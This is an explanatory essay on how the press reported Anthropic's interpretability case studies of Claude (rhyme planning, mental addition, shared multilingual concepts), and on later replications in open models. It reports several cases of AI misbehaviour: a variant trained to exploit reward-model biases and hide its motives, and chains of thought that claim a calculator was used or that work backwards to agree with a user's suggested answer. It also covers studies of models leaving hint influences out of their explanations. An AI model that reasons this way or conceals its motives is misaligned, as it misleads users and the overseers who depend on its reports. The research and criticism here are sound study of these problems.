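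Olah wrote that he and many other researchers had long believed that to predict the next word really well "you need to do a lot more". He gave the example of asking Claude what to call someone who studies the stars. Claude answers "An astronomer", and to choose "An" over "A" it has to have some idea that a word beginning with a vowel is coming. Training on the next word alone therefore rewards a model for looking further ahead, which Olah called "a kind of very, very small scale planning". In reply to a later question, he added that he had looked at the graph for this example, which Anthropic had not published, and found an "astronomer" feature driving "an".

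In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested nearly the same case. They used Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next words should be "an accountant". The largest of their five models, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. The two smallest wrote "a" every time. The researchers found features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. When they switched these features off, "an" became less likely. When they multiplied the features' activity by five in cases the model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely.

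Olah's account holds up in models that Anthropic did not build. However, when Hanna and Ameisen pushed the models directly towards a planned word, the models often wrote it but seldom changed the preceding "a" or "an" to match.

The commenter who brought up rewards for whole answers suspected that planning came from that later stage of training. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested most of their models both before and after that stage. They found signs of planning in both versions, and stronger signs after it. Olah's point still holds, since next-word training seems to be enough to produce some planning, but the commenter was right that the later stage adds to it.

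Other readers objected more to the word "planning" than to the finding. One wrote that the word suggests a capacity for higher-order logical reasoning, and another that planning ought to involve some search through alternatives, ideally with the option of going back. In the couplet, Claude holds "rabbit" and "habit" as candidates at once but otherwise does no such search. Much of this dispute is about how to define planning, and the research that followed in 2026 made progress mostly by settling on a definition.

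Another objection was that "rabbit" might have been active at the line break only because the first line mentions a carrot. The carrot was probably part of the reason, but "habit" was also active and has nothing to do with carrots. Whatever led the model to "rabbit", the interventions show that the model then used it to write the line, which is what matters for the planning claim.

### Tests on other models in 2026

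Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the couplet experiment on Claude, because the company doesn't release the model's internal numbers. Maar and colleagues write that the result "cannot be independently reproduced" and that it rests on a few persuasive examples. Three groups therefore looked for rhyme planning in models that anyone can download.

Hanna and Ameisen require two things before they call something planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one, which they call backward planning. Finding information about a later word inside a model is not enough, because a model that always counted 0, 2, 4, 6 would have predictable future tokens without needing a plan. In Claude's couplet, the "like"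 experiment is the evidence for backward planning. Maar and colleagues quote the line that Claude wrote with "rabbit" suppressed, "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has neither the rabbit nor the comparison.

To test couplets, Hanna and Ameisen had a larger Qwen model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, so that the test models could not complete the poems from memory. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a true rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. Its usual method looks very much like what Anthropic's researchers had expected to see in Claude. It starts the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that signal the line is finishing make it attend to the last word of the first line, retrieve the rhyming sound and choose a word that fits.

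The models do register the rhyme early. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyming sound with those for another at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, a respectable rate given that they rhyme correctly in only 60 per cent of ordinary cases. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the lines written under this intervention and from the original lines, then had the models complete both with the intervention still applied. If the models had written the new lines to lead up to the new rhyme, they should have reached it more easily from those lines, but they reached it about equally often from both.

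Hanna and Ameisen did find a few features that prepare for a word a little way ahead, such as one for "night" that is active before the model writes "in the night". These appeared in a small minority of couplets. They conclude that even their largest model rarely plans several tokens ahead. Some of the best evidence against the broad headline therefore came from people close to the original research. Ameisen works at Anthropic and is the first-named author of the 2025 methods paper, and Hanna did the work on an Anthropic fellowship.

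Maar and colleagues reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They tested 23 models of between 1 and 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and called implicit planning "a universal mechanism". Their method is simpler and needs no replacement model. They averaged a model's internal activity over first lines with one rhyme and over first lines with another, then added the difference at a single token while the model was writing, a technique known as steering. Steering at the last word of the first line worked on every model, and most then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme correctly.

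That result is less impressive than it sounds, because changing a model's internal record of the word it has to rhyme with is close to changing the first line, and any model that can rhyme ought to rhyme with the new word. A better test was to delete the first line and the last word of the second, then have the model supply the missing word. If the rhyme had shaped the second line, the model should be able to use the remaining words to find one with the right sound, and all 23 models did so more often than chance. Given lines they had written under steering, the models supplied the new rhyme about as often as they supplied the original rhyme for ordinary lines.

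The two papers can both be right, because they set different thresholds for planning. A model can beat chance in this second test by preparing for the rhyme only over the last few words. Maar and colleagues print four couplets for close analysis. In two of them, only the end of the line changes, with "every trick" becoming "sun and rain" in one and "in vain" becoming "quite sick" in the other. In the remaining two, the change begins a few words earlier. Planning over a phrase therefore seems to be common, and planning over a whole line much less so.

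Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where in the text the information is. Claude's plan was at the line break, so they looked there in 14 models from the same three families. They first trained simple classifiers to guess the coming rhyme word from a model's internal activity. In the largest model of each family, the classifiers guessed clearly better at the line break than at the words after it, which could have been taken as evidence of planning. Then they checked whether the models use this information. They ran a model on a first line with a different rhyme, copied its internal activity at one token into the original run, and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme.

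| Largest model in each family | Switched when they replaced activity at the rhyme word | Switched when they replaced activity at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

These figures come from replacing the activity in all of a model's layers at once. Replacing only the most effective single layer at Gemma's line break gave 63 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 48 to 78. The range is wide because Ma and Rui used only five pairs of first lines. The gap between Gemma and the rest is far too large for the small sample to explain, and the smaller models all scored 7 per cent or less at the line break. These models use the rhyme word itself each time, although the information is also present at the line break.

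Maar and colleagues had found much the same in January. Steering at the line break had a marked effect only in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma-2-9B, an older model that Ma and Rui did not test. These results don't show that only Gemma plans, because a model that uses the rhyme word directly can still prepare for the rhyme, and the experiments at the line break don't measure whether it does.

### What the tests mean for the headlines

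These results aren't direct evidence about Claude, so they can't confirm that it planned "rabbit". The weak results for Qwen don't count against that claim either, because even models of similar size differ in this respect. The Gemma results make the finding a little more believable. Two groups that didn't use Anthropic's replacement model found that a Gemma model holds its rhyme at the line break and uses it from there. But they studied rhyming sounds, whereas Lindsey and colleagues reported that Claude had picked out particular words.

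Hanna and Ameisen also found that planning increases with model size, so larger commercial models may well plan more than any model in these tests. Size is not the only factor, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not use the line break. Only Anthropic can run the same tests on Claude, and doing so would be a good way to find out whether the other half of its poems contained plans that the 2025 tool missed.

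The evidence that language models plan ahead is better now than when reporters made that claim, but it supports a narrower version of it. Maar and colleagues also tested questions whose answers needed "a" or "an". In all 23 models, steering towards a different answer changed the article before it. Batson's guess that looking ahead happens all over the place therefore seems about right for distances of a word or a short phrase. Reporters in 2025 were impressed that a model could choose a word at the line break and write a whole line towards it, but the open models that researchers have tested seldom do that.

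The three papers seem to have had little or no press coverage. This is not surprising, since two are technical papers with cautious results and the third is a workshop paper by two Stanford researchers. The 2025 reports on the couplet in TIME, VentureBeat, TechSpot, PC Gamer and The Decoder remain as first published, with no note about the later tests.

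## The reports that the model misdescribes its own arithmetic

The addition case study has two findings. The first, which the researchers tested in several ways, is about how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two small numbers. The second is about what Claude replies when someone asks how it got the answer, and it comes from a single exchange about one sum. PC Gamer used that exchange to tell readers that they can't trust a model's explanations.

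### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The researchers gave Claude the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced its answer, 95, back through an attribution graph. One path in the graph estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers roughly the size of the inputs activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. In another path, which handles only the last digits, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

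The schoolbook method carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens column, but the graph shows no such step. The last-digit path keeps only the 5 from 6+9=15, and the tens digit comes from the estimate.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in a lookup table. A feature adds up a contribution from each of the two numbers and becomes active if the total is high enough. A single feature that detected every pair summing to 5 would have to be active for 1+4 and 2+3. But the pairs 1+3 and 2+4 contain the same four contributions, so at least one of those wrong pairs would activate it too. Claude therefore needs an intermediate step made up of such entries, which respond to particular pairs of digits.

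Lindsey and colleagues note that Claude has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, "like many people do", and call the rest of its strategy "a bit different" from the usual human methods. Anthropic's company post omits the remark about memorising and mentions memorised tables only as an explanation that the researchers ruled out, in which Claude would have stored the answer to every sum. TechSpot called the method "bizarre" and an example of "sometimes inhuman" ways of finding an answer. But many people add in their heads by rounding first and then fixing the last digit, which is fairly similar to what Claude does.

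The researchers checked the graph by changing features in Claude. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude confidently answered 98. The estimate kept the tens digit at 9, and the last digit matched that of 9+9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the same logic predicted 92, but Claude answered 91, so this logic doesn't always explain the exact answer. Suppressing the 6-and-9 entry spread the answer over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if Claude still had its estimate but had lost the last digit.

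The entry for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36. The journal began around 1960, so adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year, 1995. Claude used the 6-and-9 entry to predict the final 5. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. The 6-and-9 entry was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where Claude had to work out that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting 38 or 39 minutes would end at minute 45. These examples are much better evidence of a general adding mechanism than a single sum would be.

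### Other research on how models add

Specialists had seen much of this before. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many neurons that each apply a simple rule, such as favouring results in a certain range or with a certain pattern of digits. Anthropic's researchers borrowed the paper's method of plotting a unit's response to every possible sum, and their results broadly agreed with the earlier ones.

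*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a tidier procedure in three mid-sized models. These models represent a number as a point on a helix, a spiral that can record both the number's size and its place in a repeating cycle, such as the cycle of last digits. To add two numbers, a model combines their helices into the helix for the sum, like turning a clock hand forward by a second number of hours, and later layers use that helix to produce the answer. *A geometric calculator*, by Goodfire, a company that specialises in this kind of research, likewise describes an addition module that works on several circles in parallel and needs only a remainder from each. On a circle with ten steps, 36+59 lands on 5, the same result as Claude's last-digit path.

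Whether to call this one algorithm or a set of rules of thumb matters to the debate over whether models reason. It matters less for judging the news reports, because under both descriptions the model works on the size of a sum and its remainders separately.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the neuron-tracing study that reproduced one of Anthropic's cases, also covers addition. It reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has neurons for the last digit and for the tens digit of a sum, the same types of feature that Anthropic found in Claude. It also reports neurons for whether the sum is odd or even. The researchers checked these neurons on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

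*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) shows that a Llama model's internal activity contains information about carries, but leaves open whether the model uses it to reach the answer. Researchers trained simple classifiers to detect from this activity whether a three-digit sum involved a carry, and by layer 19 the classifiers were almost always right. That could mean the model does something closer to the schoolbook method. But by the same layer another classifier could read off the sum itself, and anyone who knows the two numbers and their sum can work out the carries.

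### The explanation that Claude gave

The researchers then asked Claude for 36+59 in one word. It answered 95, and when they asked for a brief explanation, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. They drew a graph for the 95 in this conversation too and found the same features as before, so the chat format had not made Claude switch to the schoolbook method.

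Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, where people carry the 1. It learns to do sums through the training process itself, which adjusts the model's numbers whenever its predictions are wrong and leaves it with whatever method happens to work. Neither kind of learning makes the explanation match the method. Anthropic gave the same account in its post but qualified it with "may", which is reasonable because the researchers offered it as an interpretation and did not test it.

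Claude's account is partly right. Claude does combine the 6 and the 9 and use the resulting 5, but the carrying and the separate addition of 3, 5 and 1 have no counterpart in the graph. An imitated explanation can easily overlap with the real method, because people and models are solving the same problem.

A single exchange shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can misdescribe how it reached a right answer, but not how often this happens or whether it would happen with a different sum or wording. The wording matters because people who ask "how did you get that?" often want a worked solution. A teacher who knows the answer to 36+59 by heart would still show the carrying to a child who asked. Claude's reply misdescribed what it had done, but it was the answer that most people asking would want. Lindsey and colleagues report no attempt to ask in a way that rules this reading out, for example by saying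 that they wanted to know what had happened inside the model.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" calls the exchange "a simple instance" of the model having a capability without insight into it, and cites the paper's cases on written reasoning as related examples. PC Gamer concluded that you can't trust what a model tells you about how it works, which is a much broader claim than one exchange can support. Later studies support much of it.

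### A right answer as an example of bad maths

PC Gamer ran a headline promising to explain why chatbots "are terrible at simple math". The article quotes MIT Technology Review's account of the two paths, which ends with Claude getting 95, the correct answer. Neither the article nor the addition case study has an example of Claude getting a sum wrong. The researchers chose small sums because most language models handle them competently.

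One could defend the headline by pointing to longer sums. An estimate plus a last digit is enough to add two-digit numbers, but a ten-digit sum also has eight middle digits that a rough estimate won't determine, so a model relying on this method alone would get such sums wrong. This is speculation about sums the researchers didn't study, however, and PC Gamer didn't make the argument.

PC Gamer's premise about chatbot arithmetic is also too strong. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues tested 12 leading models on adding pairs of numbers as large as 2^64, a 20-digit number, and found high accuracy on ordinary numbers. They doubted that the models had grasped the rules of addition, which they tested by swapping the order of the two numbers and by replacing digits with arbitrary symbols. Those doubts would have made a better story about the limits of chatbot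 arithmetic than PC Gamer's, but that story would have needed different evidence.

PC Gamer got the other half of the case study right. It wrote that Claude's explanation reflects common answers in its training data and not what the model did. This is close to what Lindsey and colleagues say and clearer than most of the coverage.

### "Admit" and "conceal"

TechSpot wrote that Claude used methods it "wouldn't even admit to using when asked", and that by describing the method taught in school it was "concealing its actual, bizarre reasoning process". Both phrases imply that Claude knows its method and hides it. But Lindsey and colleagues claim that Claude has no insight into its method, and Anthropic's post describes Claude as seemingly unaware of it.

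Patients with certain brain injuries give fluent, false explanations of their own behaviour and believe them, which neurologists call confabulation. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) notes that these patients are not lying, and suggests that language models produce something similar in structure. Healthy people do it too. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people often give plausible reasons for their choices that had nothing to do with the choice. Kahn mentioned this human habit in Fortune, and it was useful context for the sum. "Confabulate" fits the evidence better than "conceal", whether or not Claude believes anything.

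The case-study paper describes a variant of Claude that Anthropic trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score answers during training. The training also penalised the variant for mentioning those biases, so it kept its motives secret when asked. "Concealing" would have been a fair word for that behaviour. Anthropic's post described the variant too, but TechSpot used the word for the model's arithmetic.

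### Three chains of thought

In the exchange about 36+59, Claude explained its answer after giving it. Models can also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Lindsey and colleagues traced three of these. In one, the written steps matched the graph. In another, Claude invented a calculation, and in the third, it worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested.

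| Case | Problem | What Claude wrote | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The square root of 0.64 | Steps that use the square root of 64 | Claude calculated the square root of 64 |
| Invented | The cosine of 23,423 | It had used a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
| Worked backwards | The cosine of 23,423, multiplied by 5 in the next step, after the user says the final answer is 4 | The cosine is 0.8 | Claude divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8 |

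Claude had no calculator, so the middle account was certainly false. Lindsey and colleagues call it "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that disregards whether it is true. They caution that their method may have missed a calculation. For example, Claude could have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a random number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1. The company post includes no such caveat about this case.

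The evidence is strongest for the case where Claude worked backwards. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Claude moved away from 0.8. When they changed the answer the user suggested on the cosine problem, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion. On the square root problem, Claude always got 8 for the root of 64 regardless of the suggestion, though with some second-guessing. These tests go beyond a single graph because they predict how Claude will respond to new hints.

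The researchers call the example "somewhat artificial" and acknowledge that they had a clear guess about what they would find before they looked. They also couldn't explain why Claude paid attention to the hint, because their method doesn't trace what controls attention. They conjecture that features for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, might be involved, but they didn't find them in the graph.

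Kahn reported this case as a discovery that the model can end up "lying about its chain of thought" to keep a user happy. Of the three cases, this one best fits the word "lying", since Claude presented a number derived from the user's answer as if it had calculated it. But the researchers only guessed at the motive. It is also hard to find a truth that Claude was hiding, because it could not work out the cosine. Anthropic's own wording was nearly as strong. Its post describes an argument "designed to agree with the user" and says that the researchers could catch Claude "in the act" of making up "fake reasoning". Kahn also wrote that the hint was about how to solve the problem, when it was a suggested answer.

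His larger mistake concerns the invented calculation. He wrote that Claude makes up a reasoning process when it gets an easier question, one it can answer "more or less instantly". He cited Batson's "no evidence" sentence in support, but in the company post that sentence is about the cosine of a large number, which Claude can't easily calculate.

The mix-up changes the finding. On an easy question such as 36+59, the researchers found a calculation and mapped it in detail, but Claude's description of it was false. On the cosine, they found no calculation. A reader of Fortune would reasonably conclude that Claude answers easy questions without working anything out, but neither the post nor the paper reports such a case. Kahn's article never mentions the addition example, so he may have merged it with the cosine. Batson might also have used the sentence loosely in the interview, which would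 make the mistake partly his.

### How often models leave out what influenced them

Another 2025 Anthropic paper, by Yanda Chen and colleagues, tested chains of thought on a larger scale. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Reasoning for No Reason*, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen it. In cases where the model appeared to rely on the hint, Claude's chain of thought mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. One weakness of the test is that a model can copy a hinted answer without reasoning, so the chain of thought may have had little to do with the answer.

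*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (March 2026) reports a larger test of the same kind, covering 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open models. These models write a long "thinking" text before the answer that the user sees. In 55.4 per cent of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but left it out of the answer. In 11.8 per cent, it mentioned the hint in neither. The word "conceal" has some basis in the first group, because the model wrote down the influence and then omitted it, though this still doesn't establish an intention to deceive.

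Models write these explanations while working towards an answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) came closer to the exchange about 36+59 because it asked for the explanation afterwards, in a separate turn. The researchers gave four models hard multiple-choice questions along with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence made the models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, so the researchers knew what had caused many of the wrong answers.

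| Test | Models | Where researchers looked | Share that mentioned the real influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning for No Reason* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 | Chain of thought | 25%, 39% |
| *Why Models Know But Don't Say* | 12 open models | Thinking text | About 88% |
| *Why Models Know But Don't Say* | 12 open models | Visible answer | About 33% |
| *What Would Falsify It?* | 4 models | Explanation after the answer | 1.8% or less in three models, 6.4% in the fourth |

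The rows are not strictly comparable, because the last one is a share of all questions and the others count only the cases in which the hint had an effect. Correcting for that would raise the last row's figures by around half, which would still leave them far below the rest. So explanations given after the answer, like Claude's account of its sum, seem to be the least reliable. But a method of adding numbers is harder to report than a hint, because the model could simply quote the hint from the prompt, while no text describes the method.

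*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a post from February 2026, deals with methods of that kind. Researchers trained two open models to solve tasks without writing out any steps, then asked them to explain what they had done. One task was a board game the researchers had invented, in which a piece can capture only when it moves from certain squares. The models learned to play but didn't get better at explaining how, and they made up false rules for the game.

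The same post gives evidence that a model's correct explanation can be a lucky guess. In one version of a table-lookup task, the model had to add two numbers, and after training it often stated this rule correctly, but it had guessed the rule about as often before any training. Claude's wrong explanation may have come about in the same way, as the most likely thing for anyone to say about a sum. The models were small, though, and learned the tasks very narrowly. Long training on chess also damaged their ability to explain anything about chess, so some of the failures may not concern self-knowledge.

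### Reports that Claude can introspect

Other results are more favourable to the models. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models to give different factors different weights when making decisions, and found that the models could then report those weights accurately. The weights were random, so the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense, the way they could have guessed how people add.

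Later in 2025, Anthropic released *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which tests whether Claude can report on its own internal states. Jack Lindsey, the first-named author of the case-study paper, added the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time when he injected it at the best layer and strength. In one example, the model reported an unexpected pattern before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

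Lindsey calls a report introspective only if it is accurate and depends on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This dependence must run inside the model, without the model reading its own earlier output, and the model must represent the state as its own before putting it into words. He gives models' false descriptions of how they calculate as an example of inaccurate reports. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 probably fails the dependence condition too, since a model that had learned to add another way would presumably still have described carrying the 1.

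Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) said that the models answer questions about their internal states "with surprising accuracy", and attributed to Lindsey the view that they are starting to be introspective "like humans". His paper warns that the abilities may not have the same significance as in humans. A reader who followed the news would have learned in March that Claude can't tell how it added two numbers and in November that it can reflect on how it thinks. Both reports come from real findings about different tasks and different models, and the 20 per cent figure makes them easy to reconcile.

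Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, questioned whether the injection test measures introspection, because a model that notices something unusual would pass it without knowing that anyone had changed its internal activity. They added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in this condition too, even when told to distinguish injection from prompting. The researchers could not run the test on Claude, so their findings weaken Lindsey's interpretation but do not refute his result.

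*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) provides some of the evidence that Singh and colleagues asked for. Its experiments identified internal components that influence whether a model reports an injection and where in the text the model locates it. Some reports therefore depend on internal states, though researchers still disagree about whether to call this introspection.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) is the most directly relevant to Lindsey and colleagues' explanation of the sum. Its researchers followed models through training and found that the models could make a decision long before they could report on it accurately, and that accurate reports then emerged sharply. This fits the idea that models learn to do a task in one way and to describe it in another. It also suggests that further training can close the gap, which the 2025 reports on Claude's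 arithmetic gave readers no reason to expect.

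## The reports of concepts shared across languages

Claude writes in dozens of languages, and the first question in Anthropic's post is which of them, if any, it uses "in its head". Claude could have separate machinery for each language, work in English and translate the answer back, or use concepts that belong to no particular language. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found mostly shared concepts, along with some machinery for single languages and a built-in preference for English. Reporters conveyed the shared concepts well but mostly missed the preference for English.

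### The opposite of "small"

The researchers gave Claude the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese. In French it was "Le contraire de 'petit' est", followed by an opening quotation mark, and Claude continued with "grand". The attribution graphs for the three sentences look much alike, with features for smallness and for opposites leading to features for largeness. Other features, active on the opening quotation mark, respond to the language of the text and lead Claude to the right word for "large".

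The task has an operation (find the opposite), an operand (the word "small") and an output language, and the researchers tried to change each one separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features from an English prompt that asked for a synonym of "small", Claude gave a synonym in whichever language the original prompt used. When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. When they swapped the features that detect the language, Claude answered in the new language.

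The first two swaps are better evidence of sharing than the graphs. Features from an English prompt worked in French and Chinese, which would be hard to explain if Claude represented opposites separately in each language. In the synonym swap, the researchers had to turn the new features up to six times their normal strength, which leaves some doubt about how closely the experiment matches Claude's ordinary processing. But the swap began to work at about four times normal strength in all three languages, as one would expect from a shared mechanism.

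Lindsey and colleagues also found that, of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 appear in all three pruned graphs, which keep the features that contribute most to the answer. So Claude has largely the same concepts active in each language but relies on a somewhat different selection of them each time. Neither figure is in the company post or in any of the news reports discussed below.

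### How much Claude shares

One pair of opposites can't show how common shared features are, so the researchers ran a broader test. They had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each paragraph and its translation, they listed the features active anywhere in the text at each layer, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. If the English and French versions each activate 100 features, with 50 in common, the score is 50 out of 150, or a third. For comparison, they calculated the same score for unrelated paragraphs.

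The overlap between languages was greatest in the middle layers. Features at the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, which makes sense because the model takes in French words at one end and produces them at the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, and the increase was most noticeable between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet.

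In the case-study paper, the researchers call this "a higher degree of generalization". Anthropic's post says that Claude shares "more than twice the proportion of its features" between languages compared with a smaller model, and that shared circuitry increases with model scale. Perrigo, VentureBeat and The Decoder all reported this as a general pattern in larger models. A comparison of two models is weak evidence for a trend, because they may differ in more than size.

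Two of the researchers report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, that the overlap score also rises with the length of the text. Stray activity unrelated to meaning could have the same effect, so they compared the overlap between the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs with the overlap between the last sentences, which are about as long. The last sentences overlapped more than the first in paired paragraphs and less in unrelated ones. Both results suggest that the model forms a fuller picture of the meaning as it reads, and that the sharing is real. But the "more than twice" figure might change with shorter or longer paragraphs.

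A replacement model's training data could also make a language model look more or less multilingual than it is. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that a dictionary of features trained only on English text mostly captures the structure of English and represents links between languages poorly.

### English as the default

Lindsey and colleagues briefly discuss whether models think in English, and conclude that Claude uses genuinely multilingual features but that English is the default output. The shared features for "large" often promote the English words "large" and "big" more strongly than their equivalents in other languages. To answer in French or Chinese, Claude relies more on extra features for saying a word in that language. The English quotation mark works mainly by suppressing features that would otherwise hold back the English word and promote a foreign one.

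Researchers had been debating for some time how language models handle different languages. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2, a family of Meta models trained on text that was about 90 per cent English, in *Do Llamas Work in English?* They used the logit lens, which treats a model's intermediate state as if it were the final one, to see which word the model would choose at that point. When Llama-2 translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers gave "flower", and the Chinese character took over only near the end. In the largest, 80-layer version, English led from layer 41 to layer 70.

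Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 works with concepts that are "biased toward English". They did not conclude that it thinks in English. The logit lens can't read much of the internal state in those layers, because that part has no bearing on which word comes next. As an example of earlier press coverage, they cite the Estonian news site ERR News, which in 2023 carried the claim that the machine "thinks in English" and translates into Estonian at the last moment.

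Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) went further in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, a month before Anthropic's announcement. They applied the logit lens to sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and found that models first produce something close to English for the words that carry the meaning, then translate it. Steering also worked better when they calculated the added direction from English text, even if the input and output were in another language. They concluded that models make their key decisions in a space closest to English.

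Lindsey and colleagues cite both papers, and their position is close to that of Wendler and colleagues. Later researchers have cited Lindsey and colleagues in support of opposite views. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites the case-study paper as evidence of internal "English-thinking", while *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites it as evidence that Claude has language-agnostic concepts. Both citations are defensible because the paper contains both findings, but each gives only half of the result.

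### What the post and the news reports kept

In its post, Anthropic asked what language Claude uses in its head but did not mention English in its answer. It hedged in other ways, writing that Claude "sometimes" thinks in a shared space and that the shared features indicate "a degree of" universality. The table compares how each version treats the two complications and what it calls the shared space.

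| Version | Parts that serve one language | English as the default | Name for the shared space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Yes | Yes | "In a sense", a "universal mental language" |
| Anthropic's post | Only as a last step of translation | No | "A kind of universal 'language of thought'" |
| VentureBeat | Yes, in a quotation from the paper | No | "The same internal blueprint" |
| Perrigo, TIME | Yes, features for the language of the question | Partly: English shapes the concepts | "Non-linguistic" space |
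| The Decoder | Only as a last step of translation | No | "Universal language of thought" |
| Kahn, Fortune | Only as a last step of translation | No | "Conceptual space" |
| TechSpot | Only as a last step of translation | No | "Language-neutral circuits" |

VentureBeat wrote in its second paragraph that models use the same blueprint "regardless of language". Further down, it quoted the researchers' statement that Claude uses "a mixture of language-specific and abstract, language-independent circuits". The quotation is accurate but the summary is too strong, so readers who stopped early saw only the overstatement. SiliconANGLE (2025) described the mixture plainly on the day of the announcement, reporting that some of Claude's components understand only one language and others are language-agnostic.

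Fast Company Middle East also told readers that models "do both", but it wrongly said that the researchers had asked Claude to translate simple sentences and tracked the "tokens" that overlapped. The prompts in the three languages had no tokens in common, which is why the shared features were interesting. The mistake about translation probably came from Anthropic's post, which says "we show this by translating simple sentences into multiple languages". Claude did translate the paragraphs for the overlap test, but only to prepare the material, and the researchers then measured how it processed each version.

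Kahn wrote that common concepts are in "the same set of neurons", but the researchers had found shared features. He was otherwise careful, writing that Claude doesn't have "completely separate" components for each language and that it "seems to" reason in a shared space.

TechSpot took the finding to mean that Claude isn't just repeating memorised translations but applies concepts across languages "almost like a human would". The swaps in the case study support the point about memorisation, but the study didn't compare Claude with people, so it doesn't support the likeness to humans. Psychologists have also long debated how bilingual people store meanings. Tree of Woe, a newsletter, went further and called the shared concept of largeness "thought".

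TIME covered this best. Perrigo wrote that the finding wasn't "entirely new", since researchers had conjectured for years that models work in a space outside language and had found evidence for it. He reported Chris Olah's narrower claim that Anthropic's was the most detailed account yet of how this happens. He was the only one of these reporters to raise the dominance of English, warning that speakers of less common languages would have to deal with concepts shaped by English and the cultures that use it. He didn't mention the researchers' evidence that English is Claude's default, which would have supported his warning. That default also makes "non-linguistic" too strong a word for the space.

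Another omitted point was probably too technical for any news report. The step from "small" to "large" seems to depend on attention, which the original method couldn't explain. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) returned to the French sentence with an extended method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They traced the step to a limited set of attention heads, the units that make up the attention layers, and found that these heads respond to the features for "opposite". When they suppressed those features within the heads, Claude began to offer "petit" itself and French synonyms such as "faible". This filled the main gap in the case study and agrees with the original account.

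### The phrase "language of thought"

The phrase "language of thought" comes from philosophy. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people think in an inner language, often called Mentalese, that is different from any language they speak. On this view, a thought is like a sentence, built from meaningful parts according to rules, so rearranging the parts makes a different thought. This would explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the time lacked this kind of structure and so could not explain how people think.

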